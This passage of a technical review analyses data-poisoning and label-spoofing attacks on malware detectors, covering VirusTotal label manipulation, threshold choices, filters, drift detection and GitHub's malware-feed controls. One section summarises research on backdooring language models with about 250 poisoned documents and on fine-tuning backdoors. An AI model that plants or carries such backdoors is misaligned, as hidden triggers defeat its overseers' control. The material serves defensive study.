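A detector gives each file a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a cut-off that the defender chooses. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more malware. The detection rates in the table are for a cut-off that flags 0.1% of harmless apps.

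| Detector | Malware detected, clean data | Malware detected, 1% poisoning | TikTok flagged, 0.1% false alarms | TikTok flagged, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 60.1% | 56.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 60% | 80% |
| MaMaDroid, decision trees | 60.0% | 56.4% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, decision trees | about 67% | less than 2 points lower | 80% | 100% |

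The availability attack was weak at a 1% poisoning rate. Lan and colleagues write that this rate can degrade performance by 15% when few false alarms are allowed, but the largest drop here was 11.6 percentage points, in a neural network whose results had a standard deviation of 13.5 points before poisoning. The best detector dropped by 1.3 points. At a 10% poisoning rate, the neural network caught only 6% of malware, but the decision trees with Drebin's features still caught 77%.

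The same 1% poisoning rate also did more damage in a training set of 800 apps, where the neural network lost 20 points and the other two Drebin detectors lost 5 to 6. A given rate may therefore do less damage as the dataset grows, though results on the small set varied a lot.

Five altered copies are a more serious threat, but whether the attack worked depended on the detector's cut-off. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it nearly always worked. At 0.1%, it failed completely against two of the five detectors, and the linear classifier did not flag TikTok even after 1,000 copies. The 0.1% setting is closer to commercial practice, because a product that flagged one harmless app in 100 would be hard to sell.

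TikTok was also the only target. A large vendor would probably have many genuine versions of such a popular app in its benign data, and those would counteract the altered copies. A small developer's new app would have less protection.

### Verdicts changed in both directions

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, released in September 2026, Yang and colleagues object that AndroVenom needs a known blind spot and can only turn harmless files into supposed malware. Their method, Bi-Iocane, works on Windows programs and is meant to avoid both limits. It scans a file repeatedly to find the few small parts that an engine's verdict depends on. Changing those parts in malware can make the engine miss it, and copying such parts into a harmless program can get that program flagged. The altered files don't have to work, because they only have to look like valid programs to a feature extractor.

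The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector but needs extensive access to the antivirus engines, so Yang's team ran 13 antivirus products on its own computers. Targeting one engine at a time, the team removed the malicious verdict from an average of 91% of malware. It also tried to get harmless files flagged as malicious, and found effective fragments for ten of the 13 engines. With those fragments, it got an average of 86% of harmless files flagged across the ten engines, or 66% across all 13 if the other three count as zero.

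The team then combined all 13 engines into one labelling source, which labelled a file malicious if any engine detected it and benign otherwise. Yang and colleagues call this rule conservative, but that is true only for attacks that try to get malware labelled benign. The rule makes it easy to get a benign file labelled malicious, because one mistaken engine is enough.

Getting malware past all 13 engines is harder than getting it past one. If failures at different engines were independent, the chance of getting past all 13 would be about 28%, the product of the individual success rates. All 30 malicious targets in the poisoning experiment were files whose labels had been successfully changed, so the results leave out malware that an attacker would have failed to get mislabelled.

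The poisoning experiment used 241,070 Windows programs and eight detectors, including ones that read raw bytes, analyse a program's structure or treat the file as a picture. It had 60 targets, half malicious and half harmless. For each target, the team placed between five and 100 altered copies in the training set, retrained the detectors and tested them on the unaltered original.

| Altered copies per target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Success, labels from 13 engines | Success, labels from Microsoft Defender alone |
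|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 56.25% | 64.58% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 70.42% | 79.79% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 82.08% | 90.63% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 83.33% | 94.79% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 92.08% | 97.92% |

The headline result is a 92.08% success rate with 0.06% of the training data poisoned per target. That is 100 files for each target, but the 60 targets together had 6,000 poisoned files, or 3.711% of the training data. An attacker with one target would not need all 6,000, but the other targets' files could also have affected the success rate.

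In a smaller test, Yang's team poisoned the detectors for one target at a time, first the WannaCry ransomware and then a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 copies, all eight detectors misclassified both. So 0.06% can be enough by itself, although the evidence comes from two files.

The attack succeeded 96.66% of the time at hiding malware and 87.50% of the time at getting harmless programs flagged. The team suggests that the second rate is lower because a harmless file needs several fragments to fool several engines, which moves its features further from the original's. The detectors' average F1 score on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a vendor's routine tests would probably not reveal the attack.

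All of this assumes that the defender collects the files. Yang's team added them directly to the training set and stated that the results are conditional on collection. Getting 100 copies into the training set would take about 2,200 uploads at the 4.5% yield in the first section's invented example.

### The two directions on VirusTotal

Thirteen engines are a manageable but not equivalent substitute for VirusTotal's roughly 70, so Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered pieces of malware, along with the originals, to VirusTotal itself.

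The average number of detections for the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.90, which is enough for a malicious label under most rules in use. For the malware, the average fell from 52.40 to 29.43, but almost anyone who counts detections would still label a file with 29 as malicious, since a benign label usually requires none or very few. On the real platform, the team showed that an attacker can get harmless programs labelled as malware, but not that an attacker can get malware labelled as benign.

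The changes to the malware targeted at most 13 engines, yet about 23 detections disappeared. Likewise, fragments that worked on at most ten engines in the laboratory produced 26 detections. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that some engines' verdicts are strongly correlated. It also means that an attacker can influence many engines by studying a few.

Yang's team argues that removing the remaining detections may be feasible, because changes aimed at all 70 engines would still affect only a tiny part of the file. But the size of the change may not be the main obstacle. If an attacker had an independent 91% chance of getting past each engine, only roughly one malware file in 750 (0.91⁷⁰) would get past all 70. Correlation between engines would improve those odds, perhaps by a lot. The 96.66% success rate for hiding malware applies to a laboratory labelling source, and not to VirusTotal,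 until someone gets a well-known piece of malware down to zero detections this way.

### How the threshold changes the outcome

Whether an altered file gets the label the attacker wants depends on how many detections the defender requires. Some defenders use a simple rule, labeling a file malicious if at least t engines flag it and benign otherwise. Others use a rule with a gap, labeling a file malicious if at least t engines flag it and benign if none do, and discarding the rest.

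The table applies some thresholds to the average counts from both studies. Individual files will differ.

| Detections required for a malicious label | Example | Altered Android apps (13) | Altered harmless Windows programs (25.90) | Altered Windows malware (29.43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of the 115 papers surveyed by Zhu and colleagues | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| 4 | Recommended in *MH-1M* for Android | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
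| 5 unrelated engines | EMBER2024 | Probably malicious | Probably malicious | Probably malicious |
| 15 | APIGraph, an Android dataset | Mostly not malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| More than 40 | Original EMBER | Not malicious | Not malicious | Not malicious |

The low thresholds in the first three rows do not stop attacks on harmless software, but they do keep the altered malware out of the benign half. The EMBER2024 entries are marked "probably" because neither study reports how many of the detections came from unrelated engines.

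At a threshold of 15 detections, AndroVenom mostly stops working. The paper reports "13 ± 2" detections, which suggests a standard deviation of 2. If so, fewer than a quarter of the altered apps would reach the threshold. An attacker could respond by adding a file that more engines recognise, or several files. In one of the paper's case studies, an altered game got 22 detections.

In the bottom row, the outcome depends on the kind of rule. The original EMBER rule has a gap between its two labels, and all three kinds of altered file fall into it, so they receive neither label. A defender who used the same threshold without a gap would label the altered malware benign, because its detection count has fallen from 52, above the threshold, to 29, below it. The attack on malware would then succeed on VirusTotal without bringing detections close to zero.

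Raising a simple threshold therefore protects harmless software but lets malware into the benign half. On these averages, only thresholds from 26 to 29 would label both kinds of Windows file correctly, and there is no reason to expect that range to hold for the next attack. A gap avoids this trade-off because the attacker then needs at least t detections to get a harmless program labeled malicious and exactly zero to get malware labeled benign.

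High thresholds cause problems even when nobody is attacking. Anderson and Roth called the original EMBER relatively "easy", since malware that more than 40 engines recognise is rarely hard to detect. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets from the same years, with thresholds of 15 and 4. Five detectors all scored higher on the dataset with the threshold of 15. The datasets also differed in where the apps came from and how their creators dated them, so the threshold may explain only part of this. *LAMDA* (2025), another Android benchmark, warns that a threshold of 10 or more may miss real malware, while a lower one lets in noise. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports that researchers rarely use a threshold as high as 40 and cites earlier work that found it ineffective.

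Researchers have mostly chosen thresholds for accuracy on ordinary data. *MH-1M* (2025), for example, recommends a threshold of 4 detections, which worked best overall when the team labelled the same apps with thresholds from 1 to 8 and trained a model on each version. This is a sensible way to handle ordinary disagreement between engines, but the tests show little about how a threshold would perform against an attacker who can deliberately produce 13 or 26 detections.

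### Benign files from curated stores

Dataset builders can counter half of this threat by taking benign files only from curated stores. Altered malware then never reaches the benign half of the training set, even if it has no detections.

The reply does not apply to harmless programs that engines flag by mistake, because those enter the training data through the malicious half. Attacks that get harmless programs labeled malicious are also the ones that worked on VirusTotal. A vendor with a curated benign half therefore has less reason to worry about hidden malware than about false alarms on software that somebody has chosen to discredit, similar to the printer incident of 2013.

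Some datasets also close this route. One of the two that Chow's team compared, Transcendent, takes all of its apps, including the malicious ones, from app stores and uses VirusTotal only for labels. Uploading an altered app to VirusTotal would achieve nothing unless the attacker first got it into a store. Google Play supplied 91% of the apps, and two Chinese stores supplied the rest. Google Play might well reject an app containing a known malicious file, but neither Lan's team nor Yang's tested this.

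EMBER2024 takes both its files and their labels from VirusTotal. Its repeat scans give some protection against altered malware. Joyce's team collected 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that later had enough detections to count as malicious. Yang and colleagues list repeat scans among the safeguards they did not test.

*MALET & Katalina* (2026) takes a middle approach for Mac software. It gives a file that no engine detects a high-confidence benign flag only if there are other grounds for trusting it, such as where it came from. Altered malware that evaded every engine would still have to fake those grounds to get the flag.

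Curation leaves out much of the harmless software that customers run, because stores don't carry it. Chow's team also lists the choice of app markets as one of five factors that can distort results.

### Filters that remove the wrong files

Standard filters for poisoned data did badly in both studies. Lan's team tried Deep k-NN, which compares each training file with its k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the file if most of those neighbours have a different label. The test used 100 altered copies of TikTok, and the table shows results at a 0.1% false-alarm rate with k = 11.

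| Detector | TikTok flagged, without and with the filter | Malware detected on clean data, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, decision trees | 80%, 0% | 88.2%, 72.6% |
| Drebin, neural network | 30%, 80% | 51.9%, 57.0% |
| MaMaDroid, decision trees | 100%, 0% | 58.9%, 12.1% |
| MalScan, decision trees | 100%, 0% | 66.8%, 14.3% |

The filter stopped the attack on three detectors, but two of those became almost useless. For most customers, a detector that finds 12% of malware is worse than a false alarm about TikTok. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the filter hardly helped, and the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time against every detector.

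Lan's team explains that the altered copies sit close together, so each one's neighbours are mostly other copies with the same wrong label. The filter might therefore do better against the five-copy attack, because each altered copy would have at most four others among its 11 nearest neighbours, and correct labels could outvote them. The team did not report that test.

Yang's team tried six defences against Bi-Iocane. With labels from 13 engines, they lowered the attack's success rate from 92.08% to between 82.14% and 86.67%. Five of the defences were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Poisoned files made up less than 4% of the data, so a filter that ranked them correctly could have removed them all, but the filters evidently removed mostly clean files.

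The sixth defence splits the training data into five parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. It works well if there are too few poisoned files to reach most of the parts. But if there are 100 poisoned copies, each part gets about 20, and since each part is a fifth of the size of the full dataset, the poisoning rate stays the same.

Methods for correcting wrong labels work best on random errors, but an attacker's errors are concentrated around a target. *LAMDA* notes that errors that depend on a file's features do more harm than evenly spread ones, even at low rates. According to *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025), a leading correction method handles random errors well but is less effective on new malware variants that antivirus engines have missed. The labeling errors on those variants are accidental, and deliberate errors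 are unlikely to be easier to correct.

### Defences closer to the cause

Some better options follow from how label spoofing works. Lan's team recommends including resource files in a detector's features, so that it could learn that the added file, and not the rest of the app, explains the malicious label. This would weaken AndroVenom, but Bi-Iocane does not depend on a blind spot in the detector's features. Vendors could also keep a list of trusted developers' digital signatures, since altering an app invalidates its original signature. The list would protect well-known apps from false alarms but leave out small developers, who are perhaps the easiest to harm.

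Yang and colleagues suggest limiting how many near-identical files can enter the training set. This would directly restrict their own attack, which needs many slight variants of one file. If a defender kept one such file a week, as EMBER2024 does, an attacker would need at least five weeks to place five variants and almost two years to place 100. The attacker could make the variants more different from each other, but their features would then move away from the target's and the attack would weaken.

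They also recommend a closer look at files whose labels are disputed or change suddenly. Running a file in a sandbox would show that an altered harmless program is still harmless, but a vendor lacks the resources to do this for every file on which engines disagree. Lan's team proposes a narrower search for files with nearly identical features and opposite labels. Label spoofing produces such pairs whenever the training set also contains the original program with its correct label. Someone would still have to examine each pair, because criminals also add malicious code to copies of popular apps, and those copies are correctly labeled malicious. The search would also miss a target that the vendor has never seen, such as a competitor's program that is about to be released.

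## Collection, filtering and retraining as part of the threat model

Vendors have to keep retraining their detectors because malware and ordinary software both change over time, a problem known as concept drift. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Each update gives an attacker another chance to insert data. It also lets the defender choose which new files to discard, label automatically or show to an analyst, choices that are not visible when the dataset is treated as fixed.

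Labels are the main bottleneck. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that accurate labels require either expert reverse engineering or slow sandbox runs, neither of which scales. Letting the detector label its own training data is cheaper but risky. Chen and colleagues mention an Android system that did this and, according to later research, quickly poisoned itself without any attacker.

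### A small edit and a wrong label

Dolejš and colleagues tested what one poisoned update does to a Windows malware detector. Their attacker cannot see the defender's model or private data but knows roughly which features the model uses. The attacker trains a stand-in model on public data, then adds parts of harmless programs to real malware, looking for versions that the stand-in classifies as benign. These parts are either sections or entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses, and the malware still works after they are added.

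The table shows the results when the defender wrongly labels these files benign and trains on them.

| Added to each malicious file | Poisoning rate | Malware detected (recall) | False alarms | Decision threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.597 | 0.992 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.794 | 0.992 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.674 | 0.993 |
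| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.678 | 0.993 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.701 | 0.992 |
| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.700 | 0.992 |

When the defender labelled the same files correctly, performance stayed stable. The attack therefore depends on a labelling error that the experiment assumes.

The drop in recall from 0.947 to 0.860 is also less serious than it looks. The AUC fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918, so the poisoned detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. But its alarm threshold was much higher, so it missed more malware and raised fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold would probably recover much of the lost recall.

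Dolejš's team does not explain why the threshold rose, but a plausible reason is that the data used to set it contained malware labelled benign. The defender was aiming for a false alarm rate of 0.5%, or five per 1,000 benign files. If half the clean data is malicious, a poisoning rate of 2.85% means that about 55 of every 1,000 training files labelled benign are really malware. If the defender sets the threshold on data like this and the detector still gives most of those 55 files high scores, the threshold has to rise above nearly all of them to meet the target. Setting it on a separate set of trusted files would avoid this.

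The smallest edit did the most damage. The team suggests that lightly edited files may lie closer to the boundary between the classes, but the edit itself may have mattered little. Adding two imports hid only 2.9% of the malware that the stand-in had previously detected, compared with 50.8% for the heaviest edit, so most of the poisoned files with two added imports were probably malware that the stand-in had already missed. Unedited files with the same wrong labels might do similar harm, but the team did not report testing this. The experiment used 12,500 files and a single update, so a rate of 2.85% means a few hundred poisoned files at most.

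### What the filter caught

The team also tested a filter made of three small detectors, which examine byte frequencies, text strings and libraries, and file structure. A new file enters the training set only if all three agree on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the files with eight added imports and eight added sections. The structural detector alone caught 94.2%, and the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%.

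Those were the most heavily edited files, but they lowered recall by only 1.6 percentage points, while the files with two added imports lowered it by 8.7. Dolejš and colleagues write that the structural detector is good at spotting import changes too, but they give no rejection rate for the two-import files and did not retrain the detector on what got through. The 95.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much damage the filter would prevent.

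The filter kept 84.5% of clean data. At that rate, it would hold back 155,000 files a day from a feed of a million clean ones, far too many for analysts to examine. The three detectors disagree on these files, so they may well include the new kinds of software the defender was retraining to learn. Some training methods could use the files without labels, but the files could still be poisoned. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) points out that unlabelled data gets less review, and shows that inserting examples equal to just 0.1% of the dataset can manipulate a model.

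### How often the labels have to be wrong

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) explores the wide range between all labels being wrong and all being correct. The defender copies labels from another detector, and some altered malware fools that detector. The share of altered files that get a benign label is written as τ.

With τ = 1 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the share of altered malware that got past the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Adding altered malware generally made the detector better at catching it when τ was 0.1 or below, because most of the labels were right, but made it worse when τ was 0.2 or above. On a second dataset, where the detector missed 72.9% of altered malware before poisoning, the added files still helped at τ = 0.2.

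The break-even point will differ for other detectors. The first dataset contained few malware families, and a detector trained on it found only 27.5% of the malware in the second. Still, the experiment identifies something threat models rarely include, the labelling source's error rate on the attacker's own files. An engine that is 99% accurate on ordinary files might be wrong about most files designed to fool it.

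### Files chosen because they look unusual

According to *Trident* (2026), the usual answer to drift is active learning, in which experts periodically label a selection of new files for retraining. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the system picked the 50 to 200 apps it was least certain about each month, and analysts labelled them. With 200 labels a month, it missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

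Expert labels should be harder to falsify than antivirus verdicts, but the attacker can influence which files the experts see. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) warns that choosing the files the detector is least certain about helps an attacker, who can design files to lie near its boundary. Such a file could have a good chance of reaching the training set, even if an ordinary upload has a tiny one. Chen's team acknowledges that these files could do harm even when labelled correctly, and says that defending active learning against poisoning is an open problem.

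Defenders can partly counter this by choosing which files to label less predictably. In experiments in *Adversarial Learning* (2017), an attack on active learning succeeded even though every label was correct, but it failed when the defender mixed several ways of selecting files, which did not make learning significantly less efficient. If defenders retrain only when they detect drift, as studied in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), an attacker might also be able to trigger an update by sending enough unusual files.

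### Attacks on two drift detectors

Yang, Lie and Papernot, at the University of Toronto, attacked the selection step directly in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, released in August 2026. A drift detector works beside the malware detector and picks out new files that differ from the training data. They tested two:

- CADE uses an autoencoder to place files in a space where similar files lie close together. For each class, it scores a file as |d − m| / (b·m), where d is the file's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance for that class's training files and b is a constant. A file that scores high for both the benign and the malicious class has drifted.
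- Transcendent calculates a number p for each class, the share of its training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. It multiplies p for the predicted class by 1 − p for the other class. With values of 0.6 and 0.1, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With 0.05 and 0.02 it is 0.049, which suggests drift.

The attacker, who knows 10% of each class in the original training data, adds a trigger to correctly labelled harmless files and later to malware. An analyst reviews the 500 most drifted files in a month, so the attack succeeds only if the detector classifies the triggered malware as benign and the malware is not among those 500. The poisoned files must therefore look unusual enough for the defender to select them for training, but malware with the same trigger must look ordinary after retraining.

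A budget of 500 files is generous. It covers 8% of the month's 6,212 Windows files and 12% of its 4,103 Android apps, while 50 labels a month in Chen's main dataset covered 1%. A smaller budget would make it easier for malware to escape review, but it would also leave room for fewer poisoned files. The Toronto team inserted up to 4,000 poisoned Android apps, nearly as many as the apps that arrived that month, and assumed that analysts could quickly check each one.

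Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful, as happened with CADE and with Transcendent when it was built on an autoencoder. The team attributes this to the autoencoder having to keep different files distinguishable when there is limited room around the benign centre. As poisoned files fill that area, the retrained autoencoder moves files with the trigger outwards, where they look like drift. In one Windows test, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance from the benign centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. The distance hardly changed (1.77 and 1.67) when the attacker designed the trigger with an ordinary neural network instead, so this effect is not a dependable defence.

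The two drift detectors also tend to miss different kinds of files. Transcendent measures how far a file is from the boundary between the classes, so a file far on the benign side can seem normal even if it resembles no real program. CADE measures distance from the centre of the class and is more likely to flag such a file. In the tests without poisoning, very large changes to malware eventually made CADE more likely to flag it. Transcendent was much easier to evade in these tests when it was built on an ordinary neural network than on an autoencoder.

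The study also tested the same changes with and without poisoning, a comparison that poisoning papers often leave out. The table gives the share of malware that got past the malware detector alone when the changes were designed with an ordinary neural network.

| Data and size of change | Without poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest change | 77.7% | 85.5% (1,000 files) |
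| Windows, largest change | 100% | 100% (1,000 files) |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% (4,000 apps) |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% (4,000 apps) |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes to the malware. When large changes were possible, poisoning added almost nothing, so the attacker could skip it and just disguise the malware.

### Number or share

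The number of uploads an attack requires depends heavily on whether it needs a fixed number of files or a fixed share of the training set. At the 4.5% yield in the first section's invented example, placing 250 files would take about 5,600 uploads, while placing enough files to make up 1% of a 100-million-file training set would take about 22.2 million.

Studies of detectors give mixed evidence on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. For Kloft and Laskov's moving-centre detector, the attacker's share of traffic limits the attack, however many requests the attacker sends. For the attack on TikTok, five altered apps in a training set of about 33,000 were enough at a lenient threshold. In the availability test by Lan's team, a poisoning rate of 1% did more damage to a dataset of 800 apps than to one of 41,000, although it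 meant far fewer poisoned apps. Neither the number nor the share alone explains these results. Shapira and colleagues also note that an attacker who can change only a few features needs more files to compensate.

None of these experiments kept the number of poisoned files fixed while adding clean ones, which is the test that would separate the two. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran that test on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For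 the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden behaviour in a small language model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower dataset). None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. For a type of image model, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75 examples, the attack weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. A fixed number may therefore be enough across dataset sizes only if it is well above some minimum.

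These results may not carry over to malware detectors. Many detectors use decision trees, which learn differently from neural networks, but the choice of trigger may matter even more. A made-up phrase appears nowhere in ordinary text, so adding clean text adds no counterexamples. Some malware triggers are similarly rare, but the stealthy ones from Severi's team use combinations of values that also occur in real files. Suppose 500 malicious files in a training set of 600,000 happen to match such a trigger. If an attacker added 6,000 harmless files with the trigger, they would outnumber the malicious ones 12 to 1. In a set of 60 million files from the same source, about 50,000 malicious files would match and would outnumber the attacker's 6,000 by about 8 to 1. The attacker would therefore need to supply a certain share of the training set, though a fixed number of files might be enough if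 no real file matched the trigger. Nobody appears to have tested this on a detector.

A theoretical argument also supports measuring poisoning as a share of the training data. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples for an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. If N doubles, so does the limit. But this limit applies to the best possible defence, and a model trained without any defence, like those of Souly and colleagues, could fail with far fewer poisoned examples.

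When a detector is retrained, the attacker's share of the newest data also matters. Chen's system continues training from the previous model instead of starting again, which gives recent examples the most influence. If an attacker supplied 10 of the 50 apps that analysts labelled in a month, those 10 would make up about 0.03% of a training set of 30,000 but 20% of the newly labelled apps. Chen's team found that this method adapts better to drift, so it may also adapt faster to poisoned data.

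### Which assumption each control removes

Source tracking, which records where each training item came from, removes the assumption that a defender cannot connect one poisoned file to the rest. It does not stop the first file, but once an analyst finds one, the defender can look for others from the same sender. An attacker can respond by sending files from many accounts or a botnet, and the shared-library attack that Shapira's team proposed would defeat source tracking entirely.

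Attacks that need thousands of files also assume that one attacker can supply them all. A limit on each contributor would stop an attacker from doing this through a single account. If a defender accepts at most ten files a week from each account, placing 6,000 files in 12 weeks would take at least 50 accounts. That would inconvenience an attacker but probably not stop one if accounts are free. An attack that needs only five altered copies of one app would fit within a single account's weekly limit. The limit is more effective where identities are hard to obtain, as among partner companies in joint training.

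If a defender can remove batches of data, a threat model cannot assume that poison stays in the training set. Deleting the files is not enough if each new model continues from the last one, because the old model's parameters still reflect them. The defender then has to return to a model saved before the poisoning or retrain from scratch. Further training on clean data is a weaker remedy. In one of the language-model experiments by Souly's team, it weakened a backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

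A trusted test set works against attackers who need the damage to go unnoticed, but only if it covers the kind of damage they cause. Dolejš's team saw recall drop because it tested on files the attacker had not touched. In the experiment by Košťál and Jureček, the F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 both before poisoning and after the attack that let 92.8% of altered malware through. Adding altered malware to the test set would have exposed the problem, but for a backdoor the defender would have to guess the trigger. The trusted files also need to come from outside the open feed, or the attacker may be able to poison the test set as well.

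### GitHub's import of malware reports

GitHub, the code-hosting company, has described how it applies several of these controls to a shared feed used by Dependabot, its service that warns developers whose projects use malicious software packages. GitHub announced in *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) that Dependabot began importing reports in July 2026 from a public repository run by OpenSSF, an open-source security group. Anyone can contribute reports, and OpenSSF also lets trusted researchers feed in data automatically. Dependabot matches packages against a list and does not train a detector on these reports, but a false report could still cause alerts about legitimate software, much like the printer incident of 2013.

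GitHub publishes each malware report without a human reading it first, because a delay of days would help attackers who are stealing passwords now. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, the system rejects badly formed records instead of repairing them, and links every accepted record to the upstream change that introduced it. GitHub can withdraw a batch at once. If an import would create more reports than a set limit, the system publishes none of them and alerts the staff. In Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else’s database* (2026), the head of the Dependabot team argues that the system should be judged by how large a mistake it can make before somebody notices, and how quickly the team can undo it.

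GitHub also had to filter out its own reports. It contributes to the OpenSSF repository, and more than half of the new monthly reports on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, traced back to GitHub. Without source tracking, GitHub could have mistaken these reports for independent confirmation. An antivirus company faces a similar risk if it sends verdicts to VirusTotal and then trains on the number of engines that agree. The risk is greater if other engines copy its verdicts.

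In May 2026, an automated malware scanner run by Amazon's cloud division accidentally submitted 157 false reports to the shared data, and they went in before anyone noticed, according to OpenSourceMalware. Because the source was a trusted contributor, a rule that only checked reputation would have let all 157 through. One withdrawn record, OSV's *MAL-2026-4411* (2026), lists the scanner as its source and shows that the report stayed live for almost 16 hours. After the batch was removed, some of the withdrawn reports turned out to be about real malware, and Amazon had to restore them.

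GitHub was not yet importing the feed, so the accident did not test its limits. GitHub catalogued about 18 malicious npm packages a day in the year to May 2026, so the 157 reports were almost nine days' worth. A limit of five times the normal daily volume would have stopped them if they had all arrived in one import. It would not stop a single false report that an attacker submitted about a competitor's package. An attacker who wanted to delay warnings could even exploit the limit by flooding the repository with reports, which would halt the import until someone at GitHub stepped in.
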